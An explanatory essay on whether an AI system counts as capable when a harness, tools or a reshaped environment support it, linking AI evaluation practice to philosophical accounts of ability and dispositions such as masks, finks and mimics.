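# Whether an AI system counts as capable when its environment was reshaped to suit it

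## What surrounds an AI model when it is tested

A dishwasher cleans plates well inside a waterproof box that its designers built around it, but the same machine is useless beside a kitchen sink with a stack of dirty plates and a sponge. Whether it can wash dishes depends on who is asking. A restaurant owner who needs clean plates will say that it can, while somebody who hoped for help at the sink will say that it can't, and may add that the box is responsible for half the result. The sink isn't neutral either, because people built it at the height of human hands. Floridi (2019), in *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be*, used the dishwasher to illustrate how people get good results from simple machines by adapting the world to them.

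Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems that people use for work consist of a trained network surrounded by ordinary software, and often someone has also tidied up the files or web pages the system works on. When such a system repairs a program, people report that the AI can repair programs. That is a *capability claim*, a statement that a system can do a certain kind of task. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks that a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions", a phrase that was not in the definition in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Much of the difficulty lies in deciding which conditions a capability claim may leave unstated.

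### The model and its harness

A *model* is a trained network, defined by its architecture (the layout of its layers and connections) and its parameters (the numbers that training sets). The large language models discussed here take in text and produce text, and some also take in images. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts open AI models, explains that a bare model answers one prompt and stops. It keeps no memory between calls and does not run in a loop. Its output may include a request to run a program, but other software has to run it.

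That other software is the *harness*, also called a scaffold. It runs the loop, supplies the tools, determines what text reaches the model and what carries over to the next step, and ends the run. Some engineers use "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the code that executes things, but usage is loose. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) uses both words for everything around the model.

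An *agent* is a model together with a harness, able to take a series of actions. The *environment* is everything the agent acts on or in, such as a folder of code, a hospital's records or a web browser. Definitions of "agent" vary. The one in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that the agent works with little to no human oversight. For questions about testing, the definition by parts is more useful, because it makes clear what a test of an agent is a test of. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* puts it directly: whoever evaluates an agent evaluates the harness and the model working together. (Anthropic's engineers also speak of an "evaluation harness", which is separate software that hands out the test tasks, records the runs and grades them.)

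*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, formally defines a harness $h$ as three procedures, $C_h$, $U_h$ and $T_h$. At step $t$ of a task, the state $s_t$ contains the history so far, the files, any plan, the condition of the environment and the remaining budget. The harness starts each round by applying $C_h$ to this state to produce the context, $c_t = C_h(s_t)$, which is the text the model receives. The model $m$ is represented only by $\pi_m$, the probabilities of its possible responses to a given text, and its response $a_t$ is one draw from $\pi_m(\cdot \mid c_t)$. Then $U_h$ carries out any action requested in the response, records the result (a command's output, for example) and produces the next state, $s_{t+1}$. The rounds continue until the stopping rule $T_h$ ends the run. The model therefore receives only what $C_h$ selects from the state.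 A different $C_h$ gives the same model a different problem to solve, which is why Wang and colleagues assign a score to the pair $(m, h)$ rather than to $m$ alone.

### One small task, step by step

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) shows how the parts work in Codex CLI, the company's coding agent that runs on a user's own computer. In his example, the user types one line asking for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project.

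The model receives far more text than the line the user typed. Before that line, the harness adds general instructions and a description of each available tool, including one that runs commands on the computer and another that keeps a list of planned steps. It then adds notes on where the agent may write files and when it must ask permission, followed by the name of the current folder.

On the first call, the model's output includes some reasoning and a request to run the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The harness, not the model, runs the command. It then appends the file's contents to the text it sent before and calls the model again with the longer version, so the next output can draw on what the README contains. Further rounds work the same way. For instance, the model's output may request an edit, which the harness makes on the disk. The turn ends once the output contains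 a message for the user and no further tool request. In Bolin's example, the message reports a new diagram of the client/server architecture, and the user complains that the diagram is missing the bike shed. To deal with the complaint, the harness has to send the entire earlier conversation again, because the model has kept none of it.

Every model has a context window, which limits the combined input and output text of one call. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it. When that happens, Codex replaces the accumulated text with a shorter substitute. Another harness might cut the oldest messages, or do nothing and let the run fail.

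Each of these steps could have gone differently with the same model. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which compares harnesses across kinds of task, also includes permission rules, planning, and policies for retries and timeouts in the harness. Depending on the retry policy, a failed command can end the run or the agent can get a second try. The loop is optional too, since Agentless, a system for repairing software, reached competitive results with a fixed sequence of steps.

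Whether an agent succeeded depends on the state of its environment, whatever its final message claims. In Anthropic's example, an agent reports that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

### Four kinds of support

*Environmental support* is anything outside the model that somebody arranged to raise its success. It comes in four kinds.

Tools let a system do things that it cannot do, or does badly, with text alone. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an external calculator, which improves a system's performance in mathematics. The model writes the sum to be worked out, the calculator returns the result, and the answer is right even though the model did not do the arithmetic.

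An interface can make the same material easier for a model to read and act on. A model can receive a web page as its underlying text or as a screenshot. When Anthropic's engineers built a browser agent, they found text more efficient for summarizing Wikipedia and screenshots more efficient for finding a laptop case on Amazon, where the full text of the page is very long. This kind of support often extends beyond the harness to the environment. According to *MemoHarness* (2026), OpenAI advises engineers to make code repositories legible to agents, including by putting structured knowledge inside the project itself. Hugging Face's *Is it agentic enough?* measured how much work agents needed to reach an answer across successive revisions of the company's own software library. A revision that reduces this work improves the agent's results without any change to the model or the harness.

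The model keeps no memory of its own, so the harness has to supply it. The harness can leave earlier steps in the context during a single run, or store notes elsewhere and put them back when they become relevant. In one group of tasks in Wang and colleagues' study, the agent must answer a short question about a patient, such as the dose of a drug, from a history of 70 to 100 dialogue sessions. The history is too long for one context window, and the evidence may lie dozens of sessions back. Even a model with excellent medical knowledge cannot answer without some means of finding the passage and bringing it into the context.

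People can also restrict a system to situations it handles well. Floridi thought a driverless shuttle was plausible at an airport but not as the school bus for his village, where the driver has to cope with snow and missing signals. The airport shuttle doesn't need better driving software, because the hard cases don't come up there.

These kinds overlap. A program that searches a patient's files is both a tool and a memory, and a dishwasher's racks are an interface inside a narrowed domain. Separate names are still useful because the kinds raise different doubts about a success. A reader might ask whether a model or its calculator did the work, or how much of ordinary driving remains in an airport shuttle's task.

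### Changes to the model itself

Fine-tuning belongs in a different category from support because it changes the model's parameters through further training on additional data. If a developer fine-tunes a general-purpose model on a large collection of radiological images, the result is a different model. If the developer instead lets the original model consult an atlas of such images, the atlas counts as support, because removing it leaves the original model unchanged.

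*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) separates a system's identity from its operational context in its scheme for describing tests. The identity includes the system's architecture and parameters, its name and version, and whether it is a fine-tuned variant. The operational context includes its tools, its settings, how testers access it and how much computation it may use. This context makes up most of the *background conditions* of a test, the circumstances that a tester holds fixed while testing a capability. The background conditions also include the prompt and harness.

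The line between a model and its surroundings is clear in principle, but developers blur it somewhat by training models inside harnesses. *Finding the Right Fit* cites one such training method, Polar, with which one model gained 0.6 points when trained in its own maker's harness and 22.6 when trained in Codex. A model's parameters can therefore be adapted to particular surroundings, and a tester who examines only the surroundings will miss this. The opposite mistake, blaming the model for a change in its harness, is probably more common. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that a harness update can change an agent's tools, context handling and stopping rule while the model stays the same. Popular harnesses ship more than two releases a day, so when users find that a model has got worse, the harness may be the cause.

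Testers also vary the background conditions on purpose. *Elicitation* is the effort to find the prompts, tools and settings under which a model performs best. If a model fails after one plain prompt, the prompt may have been bad. Failure after weeks of skilled effort with good tools is much stronger evidence that the model can't do the task, though still not proof.

### Tiers and thresholds

Test results help determine two kinds of label. One is the *capability tier*, a named level on a scale that ranks systems by what they can do. The most famous tier is artificial general intelligence, which Bengio and colleagues define as a hypothetical AI that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Researchers use tiers to describe progress, and companies use them to describe their products and ambitions.

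A *dangerous-capability threshold* is a stated level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Developers publish such thresholds in safety frameworks, typically as if-then commitments, in which the company promises to take certain measures if a system reaches the threshold. Some thresholds concern *uplift*, how much more a person can achieve with a system than without it. Researchers measure uplift by comparing people who have the system with people who have, for instance, only the internet. Several developers have added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

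A company has every reason to count the tools and careful setup as part of what its system can do when it advertises, but it has a reason to call the tools somebody else's contribution when a capability threshold would delay a release.

### Two ways to be wrong

Organizations use capability evaluations to judge whether a system can take over particular tasks, but they often run the model in a different harness from the one behind the published score. If that score gives the model too much credit, it can mislead buyers. The harness can change the score considerably. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), the model Kimi scored 28.1 on tasks with images and other media under one harness and 72.7 under another. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) criticizes the practice of publishing such scores with only the model's name, because researchers then take them as facts about the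 model, while buyers take them as facts about the agent they would deploy. The public is no better informed, since it mostly hears the model's name and a percentage.

Buyers also face the reverse problem, when a test of the model alone is presented as reassurance about the agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, found few evaluations of the complete agentic setup. Only four of the agents had their own safety document, and developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of them.

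Underestimating a model can hide a danger. Suppose an evaluator asks a model without tools to break into a computer network. The model fails because it cannot run commands, and the evaluator records that it lacks the ability. If a user then connects the same model to a command line and runs it in a loop, the evaluator's finding no longer gives any assurance of safety, although the model's parameters have not changed. A developer that has released the parameters for download cannot control which harness people build. Subtler versions of this mistake are easy to make. Bengio and colleagues note that the results of red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, depend on the testers' instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools. The test itself may also be at fault. Anthropic's engineers describe tasks whose graders checked for a file in a location that the instructions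 did not specify, and they advise that when a leading model fails all of many attempts, the most likely cause is a broken task.

A buyer who overestimates a model usually finds out within weeks, when its work turns out to be wrong, but a regulator may not learn that a model was underestimated until someone who was harmed reports it.

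## What it means to be able to do something

The restaurant owner and the person at the sink disagree about what "can" means when applied to a dishwasher, and the same problem arises when the word is applied to a person. A concert pianist spending the night in an airport can play Chopin's Prelude in E Minor, since she has played it for thirty years, but she can't play it now because there is no piano in the terminal. She could tell the same journalist both things without contradicting herself.

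The Oxford philosopher Austin (1961) distinguished three uses of "can". It may ascribe only an ability, only an opportunity, or both, as when a person "really actually fully can here and now". The second use is easy to miss. Kittle (2022), in *On General and Non-General Abilities*, illustrates it with someone who "is able to apply for a British passport" by being a British citizen, whether or not that person could fill in the form.

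### General and specific ability

The pianist still has the *general ability* to play, but tonight she lacks the *specific ability*. A general ability is what an agent can do given its own make-up and skill, whether or not it now has the opportunity. A specific ability is what an agent can do with the means and opportunity it has at present. Alfred Mele, who used the word "specific" for this in 2003, wrote that he was able to golf, although he had not golfed for years, but that he wasn't able to golf just then because his office was too small to house a golf course. The small office did not remove his general ability, which would still distinguish him from a colleague who had never held a club.

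Tony Honoré, a legal philosopher, had drawn a similar line in 1964 between a general and a particular "can". In the particular sense, a person who tried to do something could do it on that occasion if and only if they succeeded. This test is quick but crude, since a gambler who tries to roll a six with a fair die and happens to get one passes it. Mele separated *simple* ability, which anyone who does the thing has, from *intentional* ability, which requires some control over the result, though how much is still in dispute.

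The distinction between general and specific ability matters for blame. In an example of Ann Whittle's, Ben, an excellent swimmer, is tied to a chair and watches helplessly as a child drowns in a lake. Ben has the general ability to swim, but he could be blamed for the drowning only if he had the specific ability to swim in that situation.

Philosophers disagree about whether general abilities explain specific ones or the other way around. Many treat general ability as basic, and a specific ability as a general one plus an opportunity to exercise it. John Maier has suggested instead that having a general ability means having the specific ability in a certain range of circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) leaves the question open.

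Kadri Vihvelin distinguishes between narrow and wide abilities. An agent has a *narrow ability* because of its internal constitution alone, so two exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same narrow abilities wherever they are. A *wide ability* depends on both the agent's constitution and its surroundings. Narrow ability also differs from general ability. If a surgeon anesthetizes a pianist, she has no narrow ability to play during those hours, because the drug has changed the state of her body. She keeps her general ability, since she has the narrow one at most other times.

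| Case | General ability | Narrow ability | Wide or specific ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pianist at a piano | yes | yes | yes |
| Pianist in an airport without a piano | yes | yes | no |
| Anesthetized pianist beside a piano | yes | no | no |
| Person at a piano who never learned to play | no | no | no |

### Which facts a speaker holds fixed

There may be many more readings of "can" than these. In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, Lewis (1976) held that to say something can happen is to say that it is compatible with certain facts. Context determines which facts, though sometimes not well enough, and the more facts are included, the fewer things can happen. Given only the facts about his larynx and nervous system, Lewis can speak Finnish, while an ape can't. If the facts also include his lack of training in Finnish, he can't speak it either.

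Lewis needed this account for a puzzle about Tim, a time traveler who goes back to 1921 to kill his grandfather. Tim can do it, since he has the best rifle available, long practice and a clear shot at twenty yards. But he also can't, because his grandfather died in bed in 1957. Lewis accepted both statements, each relative to its own set of facts. He objected only to switching between the two sets and then claiming a contradiction.

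Lewis did not think every choice of facts is equally good. He was not going to vote Republican that fall, and a fatalist would say that he couldn't, because it was already true in 1548 that he wouldn't. Lewis replied that this is really a fact about the future, phrased as one about the past, and that people ordinarily leave such facts out when they say what somebody can do.

The linguist Angelika Kratzer built the idea into a general theory of words such as "can" and "must". Santorio, in *Ability Modals as Causal Modals*, starts from its simplest form:

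$$S \text{ can do } A \text{ in } w \iff S \text{ does } A \text{ in at least one } w' \in f(w)$$

Here $w$ is the actual world, and $f(w)$ is the set of possible worlds (complete ways things might have been) that agree with $w$ on whatever the context holds fixed. Kratzer's full version also ranks these worlds and considers only the best. If the context fixes only Lewis's anatomy, the set includes worlds in which he grew up in Finland and speaks Finnish, so he can speak it. If the context also fixes his actual education, the set excludes those worlds.

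Some problematic possible worlds remain even then. Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, objects that it is logically possible for someone to speak Finnish without ever having learned it, and for an ape to speak it with the larynx it has. Holding the laws of nature fixed would rule out the ape's speaking Finnish, but Lewis might still utter a string of correct Finnish sentences by a fluke.

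Flukes are a problem for the whole approach. *Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2016) gives the example of a darts game in which Jo needs a bullseye to win. Her small child Susie, who hardly ever hits the board, offers to take the turn and says that she can hit the bullseye on this throw. The formula makes her claim true, because a lucky hit is compatible with everything about Susie and her surroundings. Considering only normal worlds helps little, because people can do plenty of abnormal things. For example, it would be very odd for a small child to declare that the world is everything that is the case, the opening line of Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, but Susie speaks English and can say it whenever she likes.

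Anthony Kenny's objection uses a pack of cards. A person can pick, on request, a card that is either red or black, but can't pick a red card on request, or a black one. If the formula is correct, there is a world in $f(w)$ where the person picks a red or black card, since the person can do this. The card picked in that world is either red or black, so the formula wrongly implies either that the person can pick a red card on request or that the person can pick a black one.

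Santorio keeps Kratzer's formula and adds a requirement about causes. In every world of the set where the agent does the thing, some state of the agent must be causally sufficient for it, given suitable background circumstances. An expert's intention to throw is sufficient for a hit if there is no gust of wind and nobody pushes her, while Susie's intention still needs luck. The requirement also explains why "Susie can hit the bullseye, because beginners are sometimes lucky" sounds fine, but sounds wrong if "can" is replaced with "is able to". According to Kaufmann (2026), the compatibility approach is still standard for modal words, with ability as the possible exception.

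### What would happen if the agent tried

An older idea ties ability to the will. David Hume defined liberty as a power of acting or not acting, according to the determinations of the will. In 1912 G. E. Moore turned this into a statement about what a person would do if the person chose to, and later writers replaced choosing with trying. The result is the *simple conditional analysis*:

*S can do A if and only if S would do A if S tried to do A.*

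It handles Susie well. It isn't clearly true that she would hit the bullseye if she tried, so it isn't clearly true that she can. If she tried to say the sentence about the world, she would.

Austin's golf example is a harder case for the analysis. He described missing a very short putt and kicking himself because he could have holed it. He tried and missed, so it is false that he would have holed it if he had tried, and the analysis implies that he couldn't have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the reply that the analysis concerns only specific ability, which the golfer lacked at that moment, though he kept his general ability to sink short putts. But Austin meant that he could have holed that very putt in exactly those conditions. Lewis would have agreed. He wrote that success at some tasks takes luck as well as ability, and that a lack of luck "is not a temporary lack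 of ability".

The analysis can also be too generous. Keith Lehrer imagined that somebody offers him a bowl of small round red candies, for which he has a pathological aversion, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. Nothing is wrong with his hand, and if he chose to take one he would take it. But he cannot bring himself to choose it, and so he is "utterly unable to touch one". Roderick Chisholm had published a similar objection two years earlier. (Objects give conditional analyses trouble too, since packing material can keep a fragile glass from breaking when something strikes it.)

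Mandelkern and colleagues repair the analysis by letting the thing tried differ from the thing done:

*S can do A if and only if there is an action B, practically available to S, such that S would do A if S tried to do B.*

A person may be able to do something indirectly even when a direct attempt would fail. Many people can fall asleep by lying down with a dull book, though not by trying to fall asleep. The indirect action must be "practically available", which typically means that the agent could reasonably conclude in favor of doing it, given the goal. Someone so phobic that trying to take a candy is out of the question has no such action available, and so is unable to take one.

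In *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, Kittle (2023) changes one detail of the example. The man with the aversion, whom Kittle calls Larry, doesn't know he has it. He can deliberate about red candy like anyone else and conclude that he should take one, but he then finds that he cannot try. The action is practically available and the conditional is true, so the repaired analysis implies that Larry can take a candy when in fact he can't.

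Kittle also argues that the analysis is circular. In accounts of this type, trying is the action itself, described in a way that leaves open whether it succeeds, rather than a separate event that comes before it. Asking whether Larry can try is therefore the same as asking what Larry can do, which was the original question. If an extra clause answered that question correctly, the clause would be an account of ability by itself, and the conditional would be unnecessary.

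How serious this problem is depends on what the analysis is for. Mandelkern and colleagues do not claim to reduce ability to anything more basic. In *Agentive modals and agentive modality*, Kearl and Wallace (2024) argue that a theory of which ability sentences are true can do without such a reduction, but an explanation of what ability is cannot. They think the best recent conditional accounts assume the ability to perform basic actions, and that probably no conditional account will avoid this. Kittle's example of ignorant Larry is a problem even for a theory of which ability sentences are true, because the analysis gets the truth of a sentence wrong in that case.

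Things without a will are a further difficulty, because they can do things without trying. An elevator can carry three thousand pounds, and an asteroid can cause a mass extinction. Some philosophers reserve the word "ability" for agents and say that objects have only dispositions, such as fragility, but ordinary speech is less strict. Mandelkern and colleagues say the elevator can carry three thousand pounds in the sense that it would do so if its operator tried to load that much freight and press "up". Kittle replies that an asteroid has its destructive power because of its mass, whether or not there is anything a person could try.

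### Counting successes

The missed putt suggests that a single attempt is too little to go on. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, defends what she calls the success view. In a simplified version, an agent has the ability to do A if and only if the agent does A in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which the agent intends to do A. As a fraction, this is

$$\frac{\text{relevant situations in which } S \text{ intends to do } A \text{ and does it}}{\text{relevant situations in which } S \text{ intends to do } A} \geq \theta$$

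where $\theta$ is the proportion that counts as sufficient. One miss now counts for very little against a good golfer, and one lucky throw does very little for Susie. The view also allows for degrees of ability, which a plain yes or no to "would she do it if she tried?" does not. The threshold varies with the activity. As Kittle observed in 2022, people expect a very high rate of success from somebody who "can walk" and a lower one from somebody who "can score a penalty".

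Much then depends on which situations count as relevant. Suppose a golfer sinks 95 percent of her short putts on calm days and 40 percent in a gale. If only calm days are relevant, she can clearly sink short putts. If half of the relevant situations are gales, her rate falls to 67.5 percent and the answer is doubtful, although nothing about her has changed. There also seem to be infinitely many possible calm days and gales, so it isn't obvious what a proportion of them would be. Jaster discusses this problem in the book, and Kittle, whose account also relies on proportions, concedes that it needs a solution.

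Some of the relevant conditions are inside the agent. Jaster remarks that some people can do a handstand, but very few can do it drunk. Ernest Sosa, who treats knowledge as a product of competence, built this observation into a theory with three layers, which he illustrated with a driver. The innermost layer is the *seat*, the skill in the driver's brain, nervous system and body, which she keeps even when she is asleep or drunk. The second is *shape*, which requires her to be awake, sober and alert. The third is the *situation*, which includes the road surface and the light. She has the complete competence to drive safely on that road only when all three are in place.

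Sosa's seat and shape together make up what Vihvelin calls a narrow ability, and the right situation makes it a wide one. Separating seat from shape is useful because the failures have different remedies. A person who never learned to drive lacks the seat and needs lessons, while a drunk driver lacks the shape and needs a night's sleep. If the road is icy, the problem is the situation, and the remedy is to salt the road.

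John Greco, another philosopher of knowledge, included the environment in his definition of ability. An agent S has an ability to achieve a result R in conditions C, *relative to an environment E*, if S has a high rate of success in achieving R across the relevantly close possible worlds in which S is in both C and E. Greco's example was the baseball player Derek Jeter, who had the ability to hit baseballs relative to the environments in which people normally play the game, but presumably not relative to a war zone, where he would have been too distracted. For Greco, then, "Jeter can hit baseballs" refers to an environment without stating it.

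### The circumstances behind a general ability

Even general ability is relative to some range of conditions. The pianist keeps hers in the airport because it doesn't depend on where she is at the moment, but nobody who credits her with it means that she could play in mittens. Vihvelin made a similar point about dispositions: somebody who says that a match lights when struck has claimed nothing about striking it under water or on the moon. Kittle applies this to abilities, since a person who says that she can play tennis has claimed nothing about playing in a desert sandstorm.

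The theories disagree about what an ability is, but under all of them someone must specify the circumstances. Lewis's account requires a set of facts, Kratzer's requires $f(w)$, Jaster's requires the relevant situations and Greco's requires E. The simple conditional analysis also depends on circumstances, but it uses the agent's actual surroundings by default. An ability claim is incomplete until the circumstances are settled. This applies even to general ability, which a pianist keeps on a night without a piano because the circumstances that define it include one.

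Appealing to "normal circumstances" is not enough to settle whether someone can do something. On Mandelkern and colleagues' account of general abilities, George can make great ratatouille if he succeeds in enough normal situations, meaning ones where he has the ingredients and the tools. Kittle tests the idea with four people who can each memorize a shuffled pack of cards, but only while listening to music. Marvin needs one particular song, Mary needs heavy metal, Marty needs classical music, and Margot can use any music. If anything is normal for this task, it is silence, the rule at official memory competitions, and by that standard none of the four has the ability. People also sometimes ask about abnormal circumstances, as when an army lieutenant wants to know whether a bridge can hold a company of soldiers marching in step.

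According to Kittle, the circumstances are often just the ones the speaker has in mind. When Ann asks her brother whether their frail father is able to walk to the car, both know that the car is less than 50 meters away across a flat driveway, so she isn't asking whether he can walk up hills or for forty minutes in the heat.

Ann's father's ability to walk doesn't depend on what she is thinking about. Her intention determines only which of his abilities she is asking about. He has many, such as walking one distance on the flat and another uphill, and they may all rest on the same legs and lungs.

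The circumstances also determine what we can infer from an ability. If Dina can drive on narrow, icy roads in high winds, she can drive on ordinary ones, because each of those conditions makes driving harder. In another of Kittle's examples, Dan, a nervous learner, can drive on wide, straight roads in good weather with no traffic. This doesn't show that he can drive in a city at rush hour. His ability is still useful, because a friend who needs boxes moved down a wide, straight road on a quiet, sunny Sunday can rely on him, but not on Mieko, who has never sat in a car.

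Kittle accepts the consequence even in a case that a referee proposed as absurd. A mediocre tennis player can beat a multiple grand slam champion who is seriously ill and has been anesthetized and hobbled. Someone who has never played tennis can't do even that, so the mediocre player has a real ability that the novice lacks. It does not follow that the mediocre player can beat the champion.

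## Dispositions that depend on surroundings

Elevators and asteroids have no will, so a theory of ability based on trying fits them badly. Philosophers describe what such things can do in terms of *dispositions*, properties such as fragility and solubility that concern how a thing would behave under certain conditions. A sugar cube is soluble even if it is never put in water.

Most theories describe a disposition by a *stimulus condition*, which triggers it, and a *manifestation*, which is the response. For sugar's solubility, the stimulus is being put in water and the manifestation is dissolving. Fragility is harder to describe this way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) points out, because a fragile house of cards collapses instead of shattering, and a fragile object can break from being twisted or struck. Philosophers usually avoid this problem by choosing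 a disposition whose name includes both parts, such as the disposition to break in response to a blow.

Rudolf Carnap proposed a rule for solubility that covers only things somebody has put into water: such a thing is soluble if and only if it dissolves. The rule gives no answer for the sugar cube in its box. Later philosophers turned to what would happen:

*A thing is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C occurred.*

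The simple conditional analysis of dispositions has the same form as the simple conditional analysis of ability, with a trigger in place of an attempt. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, wrote that all philosophers used to accept it and many still did, although he thought C. B. Martin had decisively refuted it. Most philosophers now agree that it is false, according to *Lewis’ Conditional Analysis of Dispositions Revisited and Revised*.

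### Masks, finks and mimics

A fragile glass packed in foam survives when somebody drops the box. In Mark Johnston's term, the foam *masks* the glass's fragility. The glass is still fragile, but the foam stops the process by which the blow would break it. Alexander Bird calls something that interferes in this way an antidote, since a poison is still a poison when somebody takes the antidote with it.

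Withholding support from an AI system can have the same effect as a mask. If the test computer blocks every command a model requests, the model may fail at a repair that it would otherwise complete with the same parameters. The comparison is looser when the evaluator leaves out a tool, because a missing tool is not an obstacle like the foam around a glass, and it is less obvious that the model had the disposition to begin with.

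Martin's example was a device he called an electro-fink. Suppose a wire counts as live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. The device is attached to a dead wire, senses when a conductor is approaching, and makes the wire live just before contact. Current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, so the simple analysis wrongly implies that the wire is already live. On its reverse cycle, the device makes a live wire go dead when a conductor touches it, so the analysis wrongly implies that the wire was never live. A *fink* is anything that adds or removes a disposition in response to the disposition's trigger.

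One objection to the reverse cycle is that if the device needs even a moment to work, some current will flow first and the analysis will give the right answer after all, while a device that needs no time would be magic. Lewis replied that many responses take a while, so they can be interrupted partway through. If the response in question is a current that lasts long enough to electrocute somebody, an ordinary fast circuit breaker will serve as the fink.

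A fink is like support that changes the model being tested. Suppose a tester sees a model fail, fine-tunes it on a thousand similar tasks and repeats the test. If the model now passes, the tester has learned something about the fine-tuned model, but the original may have been incapable, like the dead wire.

With a *mimic*, something other than the object's own disposition produces the response. A styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck. Lewis, who credits the story more or less to Daniel Nolan, imagined a Hater of Styrofoam who comes whenever he hears this sound and tears the dish apart. The dish would end up broken if somebody struck it, but few people would call it fragile. Likewise, a harness might contain a file of correct answers and submit the right one regardless of the model's output. An observer who sees only the trigger and the response can't tell a mimic from a fink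 or a real disposition without finding out what happened in between.

However, something can have a disposition even if it produces the effect indirectly. Lewis noted that HIV mostly kills by weakening the body's defenses against other pathogens, yet everybody calls it a lethal virus. An object seems to count as fragile only if it breaks in the standard way, whereas a virus is lethal as long as people die from it, even indirectly. So before deciding that outside help invalidates a success, one should ask whether the claim was about how the result was produced or only about the result.

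### Are abilities dispositions?

An ability, like a disposition, can exist without being exercised. A vase is fragile even when nobody is near it, and a pianist keeps her general ability in a room without a piano. Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara have defended the view that an ability to do A is a disposition to do A when one tries. Vetter, in *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, discusses the main attraction of this "new dispositionalism", which is that it treats old counterexamples about ability as cases already familiar from work on dispositions. If a gust of wind carries off a good golfer's putt, the wind has masked her ability. A comatose patient who would move an arm if he tried, but who cannot try, is like the dead wire attached to an electro-fink, because he would gain the ability by trying. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, nonetheless find that the view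 shares some of the problems of the conditional analysis.

Vetter's own objections begin with things people do without trying. When she scratches her nose while thinking about a sentence, she exercises her ability to coordinate her arm and fingers without trying to. Some abilities even disappear when a person tries to use them, such as the ability to fiddle absent-mindedly with a necklace. A brilliant poet may sit at her desk for days without writing a line, and then a poem comes to her while she is washing the dishes. She has the ability to write poems if anyone does, even though she isn't disposed to write them when she tries.

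Fara, like Mandelkern and colleagues, allows for indirect attempts, so the poet could perhaps try to write by going for a walk. Vetter answers that this makes abilities too easy to have. She can't jump three meters high, but she can get on a trampoline, which would help her do it. Somebody who can't swim can take lessons. If steps like these count as trying, then people already have the ability to do things they could do only with outside help or future training.

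Another theory, which Vetter draws from Ernest Sosa and John Greco, is that an ability is a disposition to succeed at something if one does it at all. This works well for archery, since a competent archer would probably hit the target if she shot at it. It fails for raising an arm. Anybody who raises an arm has an arm that is up, so the condition is trivially true even of people who are paralyzed.

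Vetter thinks both theories go wrong by tying the exercise of an ability to an attempt or a success, which is missing from some abilities and trivially present in others. She concedes that "ability" might have several overlapping meanings, but if it does, philosophers can't assume that what is true of playing the piano is true of whichever ability interests them. In *Adaptive abilities*, Mayr and Vetter propose that abilities differ from mere dispositions because agents exercise them adaptively.

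The case against the dispositional view is strong where it concerns trying, but it does not affect what is said about masks, finks and mimics. None of Vetter's counterexamples depends on them, and a gust of wind can make a good golfer miss a putt whichever theory of ability is right.

### Whether a power can depend on a lock

Vetter can jump three meters on the trampoline. One could say that she has gained a power that she lacks on the grass, or that she has the same powers as before in better surroundings. The choice depends on whether dispositions are *intrinsic*, roughly meaning that a thing has them regardless of anything outside it. An *extrinsic* property, such as being prime minister, depends on other people or things.

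Lewis thought that dispositions are intrinsic, so exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. He imagined a sorcerer who is fond of a fragile glass and has resolved to cast a protective spell the moment anything strikes it. Until then the sorcerer does nothing to the glass, so it is a perfect duplicate of the other fragile glasses from its production line. It is therefore fragile too, even though it would not break if struck.

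Lewis's other example was Willie, a weak pacifist whose very big brother is neither weak nor a pacifist. People who bother Willie get hurt, but Lewis did not want to conclude that Willie himself has a dangerous disposition, because the disposition that protects him is his brother's.

Lewis built this principle into a new analysis, which in simplified form is:

*A thing is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if C occurred and the thing kept B for long enough, C and B together would cause it to do M.*

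The full version also requires B to include everything that the thing's own intrinsic properties contribute to the cause. This handles finks. For example, a live wire with a circuit breaker has free electrons, and if it kept the relevant property when a conductor touched it, it would go on conducting. The analysis fails for masks, because the glass in foam keeps its molecular structure and still doesn't break. Lewis preferred to put the exception into the description of the trigger, so that the glass is disposed to break in response to a blow *without packing*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if the packed glass is not disposed to break in response to a plain blow, but an unpacked duplicate is, then duplicates can differ in their dispositions after all.

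Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that perfect duplicates can differ in their dispositions. She counts a disposition as extrinsic if a thing has it but a perfect duplicate might not. One example, which goes back to Sydney Shoemaker, is a key's power to open a certain front door. If a locksmith replaces the lock, the key loses this power, though the key itself has not changed. A perfect duplicate of the key, in a world where the door had the new lock from the start, would never have had the power.

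McKitrick also gave reasons to count this power as a disposition. *Against extrinsic dispositions*, which rejects her definition, summarizes what she looked for as a manifestation, the circumstances in which it occurs, a true statement about what the object would do, and an expression that openly refers to a disposition. The key has all of these. Turning it in the lock opens the door, it would do so if somebody tried, and "the power to open the front door" is an ordinary phrase. Her other examples include weight, visibility and vulnerability. A town, for instance, becomes less vulnerable to floods when engineers build a dam upstream.

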